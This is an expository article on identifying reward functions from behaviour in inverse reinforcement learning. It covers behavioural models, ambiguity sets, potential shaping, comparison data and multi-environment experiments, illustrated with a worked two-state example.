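# Identifying reward functions from observed behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

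## What does it mean to identify a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that aims to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a driver, an animal, a robot or a program. A researcher records its choices, assumes that they serve some goal, and looks for a reward function (a numerical score for each thing that can happen) that would explain them. Economists study much the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how the two fields separately arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

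Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its usual form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also found the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Identifying a reward means narrowing that set to one function, or at least to functions whose differences do not matter for the purpose at hand.

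### States, policies and returns

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities for each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In general R depends on the current state, the action and the next state, though many papers let it depend only on the current state.

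An example MDP has two states, A and B, and two actions, also called A and B. From either state, action A always leads to state A, and action B always leads to state B. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in state B and 0 for each step in state A. The discount factor is 0.5.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a path: the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. An agent that starts in B and stays there collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is 2. An agent that starts in A and moves to B at once collects half of that, or 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Averaging these values over the possible starting states gives each policy one overall score.

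The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. Q⋆ is the Q-value when the agent acts optimally from the next step on. In state A, choosing B has a Q⋆ of 1, while idling for one step and then moving has a Q⋆ of 0.5.

### Why infer a reward at all

Imitation learning trains a machine to copy an expert's action in each state, but the expert's recorded actions don't cover every state the machine might meet. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of NGSIM, a dataset of real road traffic, which holds the paths that cars took but not what each driver would have done in other situations. A machine with the driver's reward function can plan for situations that no driver in the data met. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and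 transferable" definition of a task.

Economists want transfer for a different reason, which is to predict behaviour under policies that no government has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to extrapolate from. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what those buyers would do under other taxes. The researchers found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. On a much larger scale, a team working with Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16–24%.

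Learning the reward can also let a machine outperform the expert it learns from. The machine can search for a better way to reach the expert's goal instead of copying the expert's mistakes, provided the inferred reward does not treat those mistakes as part of the goal. Sometimes people want to know the reward for its own sake. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, gives preference elicitation as such a case, and biologists have used IRL to study animals for a similar reason.

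How fully a reward must be identified depends on what it will be used for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is enough for imitation, but not for learning what a person values.

### From a reward to a policy

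Behaviour is evidence about a reward only given some assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption the behavioural model and treat it as a function from rewards to policies. Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models.

The simplest is optimality. The agent takes an action only if no other action in that state has a higher Q⋆:

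π(a | s) > 0 only if Q⋆(s, a) = max over b of Q⋆(s, b)

In the two-state example the agent always chooses B. The model is brittle because it does not allow for mistakes. If an observer sees the agent choose B a thousand times and A once from the same state, the model implies that both actions are optimal there, and therefore that the agent does not care which state it is in.

A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often:

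π(a | s) = exp(Q⋆(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q⋆(s, b)/α)

Here α is the temperature. When α is near zero, behaviour is almost optimal, and as α grows, the choices approach uniform randomness. (Many papers write β for 1/α.) Oddly, this agent takes no account of its own future errors, because its Q⋆ values assume optimal actions from the next step onwards, even though it will sometimes act suboptimally.

The soft-optimal agent, also called maximum-entropy, removes that inconsistency. It maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, where entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how spread out the action probabilities are. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the resulting policy for α = 1, and other temperatures work the same way. In each state the agent picks probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π), with H the entropy. Setting the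 derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, makes each π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). Substituting back gives the value of the state, and three equations describe the agent completely:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

V(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The first line has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, but these Q-values account for the randomness in the agent's later actions. Skalse and Abate justify this with the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection holds. An optimal agent might choose the route with changes, but a person who knows that plans go wrong may well take the direct train.

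Kang also proves that these equations describe a second kind of agent, the one economists usually assume, who always picks the best option but whose payoffs include random shocks that only the agent sees. If the shocks are suitably scaled, the two agents behave identically, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, concludes that two methods can produce the same policy while giving different meanings to the reward and the noise.

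For the two-state example at temperature 1, the soft-optimal policy takes only a few lines. The same two moves are open from A and from B, and they lead to the same places, so everything after the current step is worth the same from either state. The values therefore differ only by the current reward: V(B) − V(A) = 1. Choosing B over A changes only where the agent is one step later, which the discount halves, so Q(s, B) − Q(s, A) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in both states. Then

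P(choose B) = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 1.649 / 2.649 ≈ 0.622

from either state. A Boltzmann-rational agent at temperature 1 happens to choose B with the same probability, because the optimal values of B and A, 2 and 1, also differ by 1. The two models come apart in MDPs where some states leave more good options open than others, since only the soft-optimal agent gains from having more of them.

### The zero reward

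Suppose an observer assumes the agent is optimal and sees it choose B every time. A reward of 1 in B and 0 in A is consistent with this behaviour, and so is a reward of 100 in B and 0 in A. A reward of zero everywhere is also consistent with it, because every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. Since the zero reward fits any behaviour, it doesn't explain why the agent chose B.

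Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards that fit. Write R as a list of rewards, one per state, and P_a as the table of transition probabilities under action a. A policy that takes action a₁ in every state is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry, as The Gradient sets out. The part (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the policy, so the condition requires that a₁ lead to states at least as valuable as any other action does. For the two-state example it reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Half of all possible pairs of numbers pass, and the zero reward sits on the boundary.

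More data of the same kind will not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with making this observation in 1998.

Noise in the agent's choices helps identify the reward. A soft-optimal agent with zero reward would choose A and B equally often, so a frequency of 0.622 rules out the zero reward. The frequencies also depend on how strongly the agent prefers B. If each step in B earned 2 rather than 1, the agent would choose B with probability 0.731. Inferring the strength of preference requires knowing the temperature, however, because a reward of 2 at temperature 2 gives 0.622 again. Even when the temperature is known, many reward functions fit the behaviour. The ambiguity set is the set of all reward functions that produce the same observed behaviour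 under a given behavioural model.

### When two rewards count as the same

A large ambiguity set need not be a problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unique identification is often unnecessary, because all the candidates may lead to the same result in use. Researchers therefore call a reward identifiable up to some type of change, such as adding a constant, when the data determine everything about it except changes of that type. Whether the remaining changes are harmless depends on what counts as the same result, and researchers use at least four definitions.

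Two rewards can be equivalent in four senses. They may produce the same observed policy under the assumed behavioural model, in which case the data cannot distinguish them. They may have the same optimal policies, which is enough for anyone who will fully optimise the learned reward in the environment the data came from. They may rank all policies in the same order, including bad ones. Or they may have the same optimal policies under any transition probabilities, which is what transfer to other environments requires.

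The table compares, by each of these standards, five rewards with the original, which gives 1 per step in B. The discount factor is 0.5 throughout.

| Alternative reward | Same soft-optimal policy at temperature 1? | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? | Same optimal policies in every environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | No (chooses B with probability 0.5) | No | No | No |
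| 2 per step in B | No (0.731) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 per step in B, minus 2 for each move from B to A | No (0.57 from A, 0.91 from B) | Yes | No | No |
| 0.5 for each choice of action B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.5 for each arrival in B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reward with a penalty for leaving B shows why the ranking matters. Going to B and staying there is still the best policy, but the penalty reverses the order of two poor policies that start in A. Under the original reward, staying in A for ever returns 0 and alternating between the states returns 2/3. With the penalty, staying in A still returns 0 but alternating returns −2/3. Regret is the true return lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, which here returns 1. A learner that used the penalised reward and never found the best policy would choose to stay in A, with a regret of 1, over alternating, with a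 regret of 1/3.

In the original environment, the agent arrives in B exactly when it chooses B, so an observer cannot tell which of the two is rewarded, however long they watch. If the actions are swapped so that choosing B leads to A, an agent rewarded for arriving in B switches to the other action, while an agent rewarded for choosing B still chooses it and ends up in A. The arrival reward still gives the same optimal policies as the original reward after the swap because the two differ only by potential shaping, a change to the reward that Skalse and colleagues note preserves optimal policies in all MDPs.

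### Underspecified and overspecified rewards

A learned reward is underspecified if it ignores distinctions that the true reward makes, and overspecified if it makes distinctions that the true reward does not, for example by encoding noise, habits or the quirks of one environment. Writers use both terms loosely. They often call the inference problem itself underspecified, in the different sense that many rewards fit the data.

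A reward that depends on only some of the features the agent cares about is underspecified. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising such a reward can lead to a policy that is arbitrarily bad under the true reward. A reward tends to be overspecified when the model leaves out something that shaped the agent's choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that if the state description omits relevant facts, the learned reward may encode the traveller's beliefs or constraints. For example, if the description omits that a bridge is closed to lorries, a commuter who avoids the bridge for that reason would appear to dislike bridges.

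A well-known experiment by Fu and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, shows the problem this can cause. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent against a classifier that learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. This reward depends on both the expert's goals and how the training environment works. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The GAIL-trained ant failed completely, but the ant learned to crawl when given a reward from a method designed to remove the environment's influence.

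A reward can have both faults. In the two-state example, a reward for choosing action B is overspecified because the true reward does not depend on the action, and underspecified because it ignores the agent's state. Neither fault shows in the environment where the observer collected the data.

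## Which reward functions explain the same behaviour?

In the two-state example, a reward for choosing action B and a reward for being in state B produce the same behaviour, as do many other rewards. Under all three standard behavioural models, a reward that fits has two parts, one built from an arbitrary number for each state and one that depends on the observed actions. How many rewards fit depends on the model, because the models differ in how much the observed behaviour narrows down the second part.

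### Optimal agents

The inequalities in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* follow from the definition of an optimal policy in a few steps, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, lays out. Suppose that the observed policy takes action a₁ in every state and that the reward depends only on the current state. Then a₁ is optimal in state s if it maximises R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Since R(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, only the next state matters. With V as the list of state values, the condition is

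P_a₁V ≥ P_aV for every other action a

The values also satisfy V = R + γP_a₁V, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. Substituting this gives the condition from the previous section, (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) such inequalities, all linear in R. The rewards that satisfy them form a cone, so doubling a fitting reward or adding two fitting rewards gives another fitting reward.

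The set grows if the reward may also depend on the action. Skalse and colleagues characterise it for an agent that takes every optimal action with some probability. Their condition amounts to

R(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − d(s, a)

Here v is any function of states, and E[v(s′)] is its average over the next state after action a in state s. The penalty d(s, a) is zero for optimal actions and can be any positive number for the others. We can build such a reward by choosing a value for each state, giving the optimal actions exactly the reward that makes those values correct, and giving every other action less. With v set to zero, the two-state agent gets zero reward for choosing B and a penalty for choosing A. That penalty could be 1 in state A and 1,000 in state B without changing how an optimal agent behaves.

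If each state has one optimal action, v has n free parameters and d has n(k − 1). The total is nk, which is also the number of values in the reward. Optimal behaviour therefore imposes inequalities on the reward, but no equations.

The assumption that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes excludes the zero reward, because an agent that never chooses A must then consider A worse. If the agent might instead break ties by habit, d could be zero for actions it never takes, and the zero reward would fit again. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be demanding, but they think wrongly making it does little harm to anyone who only wants a good policy, because the learned reward still won't make a bad action optimal.

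### Soft-optimal agents

A soft-optimal agent's choice frequencies reveal more, and Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what they leave open. The first two of the three equations that describe the agent combine into π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). Taking logarithms gives

α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The third equation says that Q(s, a) is the expected immediate reward R(s, a) plus γE[V(s′)]. Substituting that and rearranging gives

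R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

So every reward that produces the policy π has this form, with V as the agent's value function under that reward. Cao and colleagues proved that the converse holds too. Take any function v of states at all, and at temperature 1 the reward

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces the policy π.

We can check this by substituting the reward and V = v into the equation for the agent's values, V(s) = log Σ exp(R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]). The two terms in E[v(s′)] cancel, leaving the logarithm of Σ π(a | s) exp(v(s)) on the right. This equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to one, so v solves the equation. The equation has only one solution, so v is the agent's value function, and the corresponding policy is exp(log π) = π.

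Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward is a list of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In an MDP with 100 states and 5 actions, a perfectly known policy would give 400 equations for 500 unknowns. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the Q-values, which combine the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. Choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another in total, but not how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward.

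In the two-state example, n is 2. One of the two free numbers is a constant added to every reward. The other is a trade-off between liking state B and liking action B. Let b be the reward for each step in B and c the reward for each choice of B. The agent chooses B with probability 0.622 whenever

c + 0.5b = 0.5

The original reward has b = 1 and c = 0, and the reward for choosing B has b = 0 and c = 0.5. A reward with b = −1 and c = 1 fits the behaviour equally well, and it describes an agent that dislikes being in B but enjoys choosing it. No amount of observation would distinguish this agent from one that wants to be in B.

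Setting v to zero gives the simplest member of the set, log π(a | s), which in the example is −0.474 for choosing B and −0.974 for choosing A. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call rewards of this form myopic. Every state has a value of zero under them, so the agent gains nothing by looking ahead. They also prove that a standard form of IRL that searches only myopic rewards solves the same optimisation problem as behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrations. An IRL method with no restrictions on its rewards may therefore return the policy rewritten as a reward.

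Boltzmann-rational agents leave the same amount of freedom. For them the value of a state is the Q⋆ of its best action, which is also the likeliest action, so the fitting rewards are

R(s, a) = α[log π(a | s) − max over b of log π(b | s)] + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Skalse and colleagues proved that the changes to a reward that preserve a Boltzmann-rational policy are exactly those that preserve a soft-optimal one. The two ambiguity sets usually differ all the same, because the likeliest action can have a different probability in each state. Two observers who watch the same agent, one assuming Boltzmann rationality and the other soft optimality, will usually have equally large sets with no reward in common. (In the two-state example the sets coincide, because the likeliest action has probability 0.622 in both states.)

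### Potential shaping

The freedom in v was familiar from a different problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to a reward so that a machine learns faster. Badly chosen bonuses change what the machine learns to do. If a robot earns a bonus for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for steps away from it, it can walk in circles and collect bonuses for ever. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the remedy for the case without discounting, which is to make the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero. Changes in altitude behave this way on a walk that ends where it began. The designer can therefore assign each state an altitude, or potential, Φ(s), and pay the agent for the change in potential. With discounting, the shaped reward is

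R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on. The γΦ(s₁) in the first term cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every path from the same starting state therefore loses the same amount, so the value of each state s falls by Φ(s), and so does the Q-value of every action there. The differences between the Q-values in each state stay the same, so the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies do too.

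Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the MDP, only potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are sure to preserve the optimal policies. Knowing the transition probabilities allows other changes, such as different penalties d for an optimal agent. Fewer changes preserve the policy of a soft-optimal agent. Shaping by Φ replaces v with v − Φ in the formula of Cao and colleagues, so a reward on states and actions is identifiable up to potential shaping, with Φ(s′) averaged over the next state. Adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping, since a potential equal to m in every state adds (γ − 1)m to the reward at each step.

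In the two-state example, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. Only four moves are possible:

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Shaping replaces the reward of 1 for being in B with a reward of 0.5 for choosing B. Under the original reward, choosing B has an advantage of 0.5 because the next state has a higher value. With shaping, the agent receives that 0.5 immediately and the two states have equal value, so a soft-optimal agent still chooses B with probability 0.622. The soft-optimal value of B falls by exactly Φ(B), from 2.948 to 1.948, while the value of A stays at 1.948.

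### Redistribution and scale

Another ambiguity appears when the reward also depends on the next state. Suppose a taxi driver turns into a street where a passenger is waiting half the time. One reward function gives 1 for the turn whether or not there is a passenger. Another gives 10 if there is one and −8 if there isn't. Both average 1, so an agent that maximises expected return behaves the same under both. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible next states and keeps the average for each state and action the same. It also includes any change to the reward for a transition that cannot happen.

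The characterisations by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues could not show this ambiguity, because they let the reward depend only on the state, or on the state and action. Skalse and Abate explain that averaging over next states turns any reward into an equivalent one on states and actions, which is why this simplification looks harmless. However, the two rewards are equivalent only for one set of transition probabilities, so the difference can matter when the learned reward is used in a new environment.

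The two-state example includes a small case of redistribution. The shaping formula gives a reward of 0.5 for each *arrival* in B. Giving the same reward for each *choice* of B instead changes the reward only for transitions that cannot happen in the original environment.

Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a positive number. This does not change optimal behaviour, but it does change the choices of soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents at a fixed temperature, so an observer who knows the temperature can detect it.

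### States the agent never visits

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the policy in every state. In practice, observers see trajectories, which show the policy only in the states the agent reaches.

This makes little difference in principle for a soft-optimal agent, because it takes every action with some probability and eventually reaches every state it can. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved this for fixed-length episodes, in environments that may have continuous states and actions. They showed that two rewards give a soft-optimal agent the same distribution of trajectories if and only if they differ by potential shaping plus changes at states and actions that the agent visits with probability zero. The starting states and transition probabilities determine which states and actions those are, whatever the reward.

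The observer sees much less of what an optimal agent would do. If the two-state agent starts in B and is optimal, it stays there for ever, so the observer never sees what it would do in A. A reward of 0 per step in A fits this behaviour, and so does −1,000. But as Skalse and colleagues note, rewards in unvisited states must not make it worthwhile to go there, so a step in A cannot be worth more than a step in B.

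When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for which combinations of weights the demonstrations can reveal. They can't reveal a combination if, in every situation the agent encounters, the expected discounted total of that combination from then on is the same whichever action the agent takes. One such combination is a reward of 1 for each step in B and −0.5 for each choice of B. Choosing B gives a reward of −0.5 now and 1 at the next step, which is discounted to 0.5, so the two cancel. Adding any multiple of this combination to the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the observer can learn only c + 0.5b.

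The paper also shows that the squared error in the weights, measured in a way that ignores invisible combinations, falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Extra demonstrations of the same kind do not help estimate the invisible combinations.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Many systems learn rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person sees two recordings of behaviour and picks the better one. A common model of this choice has the same form as Boltzmann rationality. If the recordings have discounted returns G₁ and G₂, the person prefers the second with probability

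exp(G₂/α) / (exp(G₁/α) + exp(G₂/α))

What such comparisons can reveal depends on which recordings the person sees. In the most favourable case the recordings can be fragments of any length, including single steps and even an empty recording, whose return is zero. If a person prefers a single step to the empty recording with probability p, then

R(s, a, s′) = α log(p / (1 − p))

If someone choosing at temperature 1 prefers a step in B to nothing 73.1% of the time, they give that step a reward of 1. Repeating this comparison for every transition determines the reward exactly, except where a transition is impossible. Changing the reward by potential shaping, scaling or redistribution would change these percentages.

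This is much more than demonstrations can reveal, but Skalse and colleagues stress that the result requires unlimited comparisons and noise of exactly the assumed form. The observer must also know the temperature, and people must be able to compare a single step with no step.

Comparisons of whole episodes reveal less. Shaping lowers the return of every episode by the potential of its starting state, so it does not change comparisons if all starting states have the same potential. If every episode in the two-state example starts in A, each episode has the same return under "1 per step in B" as under "0.5 for choosing B", and comparisons cannot distinguish the two rewards. Comparisons between episodes with different starting states can. Under the original reward, staying in B from the start returns 2, and starting in A and moving to B returns 1, so a person at temperature 1 prefers the episode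 that starts in B 73.1% of the time. Under the shaped reward, both episodes return 1, and the person is indifferent.

Comparisons between whole episodes show how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, which demonstrations cannot show. For example, a taxi driver turns into a street before knowing whether it holds a passenger, so the driver's choice depends only on the average reward over the two outcomes. Someone who compares a recording with a passenger to one without sees both outcomes, so their preference depends on the reward for each.

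The table shows the results for eight kinds of data. "Open" means the change cannot be detected from the data, and "fixed" means it can.

| Data | Potential shaping | Positive scaling | Redistribution across possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values | Fixed | Fixed | Open |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy, known temperature | Open | Fixed | Open |
| Optimal policy that takes every optimal action | Open | Open | Open |
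| Exact returns of whole episodes | Open if Φ is 0 in all starting states | Fixed | Fixed |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes, known temperature | Open if Φ is equal in all starting states | Fixed | Fixed |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, known temperature | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Fixed | Open | Fixed |
| Choices between gambles over whole episodes | Open if Φ is equal in all starting states | Open | Fixed |

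Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. A person who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the recordings, while one who makes more mistakes when the returns are close also reveals how far apart the returns are. In some MDPs, noiseless comparisons of fragments cannot rule out any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero, and this is not always enough information to choose well. Suppose one action earns 1 for certain and another has an equal chance of earning 0 or a prize. If the prize is 3, the gamble is worth 1.5 on average and is the better choice. If the prize is 1.5, the gamble is worth 0.75 and is the worse choice, even though the outcomes are in the same order. Asking people to choose between gambles supplies the missing information without relying on their mistakes, although it still does not determine the overall scale of the rewards.

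### Ordering data sources by ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues order these sources, and several others, by ambiguity. Source X is no more ambiguous than source Y if any two rewards that produce the same data from X also produce the same data from Y. A user can apply the same definition to check whether X is good enough for a particular purpose, by letting Y be what they want to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. If X is no more ambiguous than Y, every reward that fits the data from X leads to the same answer.

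Anything computed from the Q-values leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the Q-values do. The Q-values don't show how the reward is divided among next states, so no policy under the three standard models can reveal it.

The trajectories of an optimal agent leave the reward function more ambiguous than almost any other data source does. Even so, they are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, and so is almost any other source, including noisy comparisons and demonstrations from Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agents. The main exception is noiseless comparisons, for the reason the gamble illustrates.

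The choice of source matters more if the learner may fail to find the best policy, because the ranking of the other policies then matters too. Potential shaping lowers every policy's overall score by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states, and redistribution doesn't change the scores at all. So when the soft-optimal model is correct and the observer knows the policy in every state, every reward that fits the demonstrations ranks all policies correctly in that environment. Optimal demonstrations don't guarantee this. For example, they cannot rule out the reward from the previous section that penalises leaving B.

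For some pairs of data sources, each rules out reward functions that the other can't. Q-values can reveal potential shaping but not redistribution, while exact episode returns can reveal redistribution but not shaping whose potential is zero in the starting states. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. But they find that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment, and suggest that data from several environments could reduce it further.

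## Can watching the agent in other environments settle the reward?

Data from several environments can rule out rewards that no amount of data from one environment could. In the two-state example, swapping the actions so that choosing B leads to A distinguishes an agent that wants to be in B from one that only likes choosing B. How many environments an observer needs depends on how the agent makes its choices and how freely the observer can change the agent's environment.

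### Experiments on an optimal agent

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divided the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity concerns only the units and zero point of the reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so no experiment can distinguish them, and there is no need to. Experimental ambiguity is everything else, and it remains only because the observer has not tried enough environments. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh proved that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No experiment can rule out the zero reward, so they require a method to find the reward only if the agent prefers some states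 to others.

In one example of experimental ambiguity, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. Adding walls can help distinguish between these explanations. If the agent chooses y over x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then y has some value to the agent, and the distances show roughly how that value compares with the value of x.

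Amin and Singh then gave a procedure for an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will. It begins by finding the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay put or move to the other state in its pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. One experiment covers all the pairs and halves the list of candidates for the best state. With d states, the experimenter needs log₂ d experiments to find the best state and another log₂ d to find the worst.

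Next, the experimenter makes the best and worst states permanent, so the agent can never leave them. In every other state, the agent can stay forever or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and to the best state otherwise. If the agent stays, its current state is worth at least as much as the gamble. The experimenter repeatedly halves the range of possible values of p to approach the value at which the agent is indifferent. At that value, the reward of the current state is 1 − p, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The search runs in all states at once, so the total number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where ε is the permitted error. For 1,024 states and an error of 0.001, about 30 experiments suffice.

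Amin and Singh acknowledge that few experimenters have that much control, so they also considered one who must choose from a fixed menu of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment in which even the least informative response would eliminate the largest volume of remaining candidate rewards. A given experiment never eliminates more candidates when run later in the sequence than when run earlier. They used this property to prove that the greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than an ideal plan.

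They tested the rule on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. With a single maze, the largest error was more than 5 for every combination of maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 under the greedy rule and 0.97 under the better of two rules that picked mazes at random. The greedy rule had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

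These results assume that the reward depends only on the state, which excludes a reward for choosing B. Suppose instead that the reward can also depend on the action, with b again the reward for each step in B and c the reward for each choice of B. An optimal agent that chooses B in the original environment and A after the swap must have c + 0.5b ≥ 0 and c − 0.5b ≤ 0, so b is at least twice the absolute value of c. The swap therefore rules out an agent that cares only about the action, but it does not fix the ratio of b to c.

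### Learning over a series of tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a machine that acts for the same person in one task after another. It assumes that the person's reward in each task is the sum of an unknown part θ, which never changes, and a known part specific to that task. For a driver, θ might include courtesy to pedestrians, and the task might be to park.

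The machine can use the known part of the reward to measure the unknown part, θ. Suppose it can design tasks in which the person, in each state, either stays and takes a known penalty or leaves for a reference state with a reward of zero. If the person stays at a penalty of 0.30 and leaves at 0.31, θ for that state lies between those numbers. Since the machine can search all states at once, the number of demonstrations it needs grows with log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states. This leaves only a constant undetermined, whereas Amin and Singh's earlier experiments also left the scale undetermined.

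A machine that works for someone usually cannot choose its tasks. In this version of the problem, the machine proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is worse than the best policy by more than ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of candidate values for θ and acts as if the centre were correct. Each mistake shows that the person's policy is better than the machine's under the true θ, although it is no better under the centre. The machine can therefore cut the ellipsoid through its centre, discard the half that cannot contain the true θ, and enclose the other half in a smaller ellipsoid. Candidates very close to the true θ are never discarded, so the ellipsoid cannot shrink forever and the mistakes must eventually stop.

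If θ consists of d numbers between −1 and 1, the machine makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, whatever the tasks are and however many there are. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

A bound on the number of mistakes does not guarantee that the machine identifies the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the machine can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, without learning what else the person cares about. Amin and colleagues show that the machine knows θ to within ε once no possible task could cause another mistake, but the machine cannot ensure this if someone else picks the tasks. The bound also counts a disastrous mistake the same as a slight one, and it relies on the person to notice both.

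### Two environments and a soft-optimal agent

The choice frequencies of a soft-optimal agent give equations instead of inequalities, so two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues proved this from their formula for a single environment, which builds every fitting reward from the observed policy and an arbitrary value v(s) for each state. If the same reward produces policy π₁ in one environment and π₂ in another, the formula must give the same answer for both:

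α log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = α log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in each environment. With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values v₁ and v₂. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the policy. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if no other freedom remains. Then either the reward is identifiable up to a constant, or no reward explains both policies and one of the observer's assumptions is wrong.

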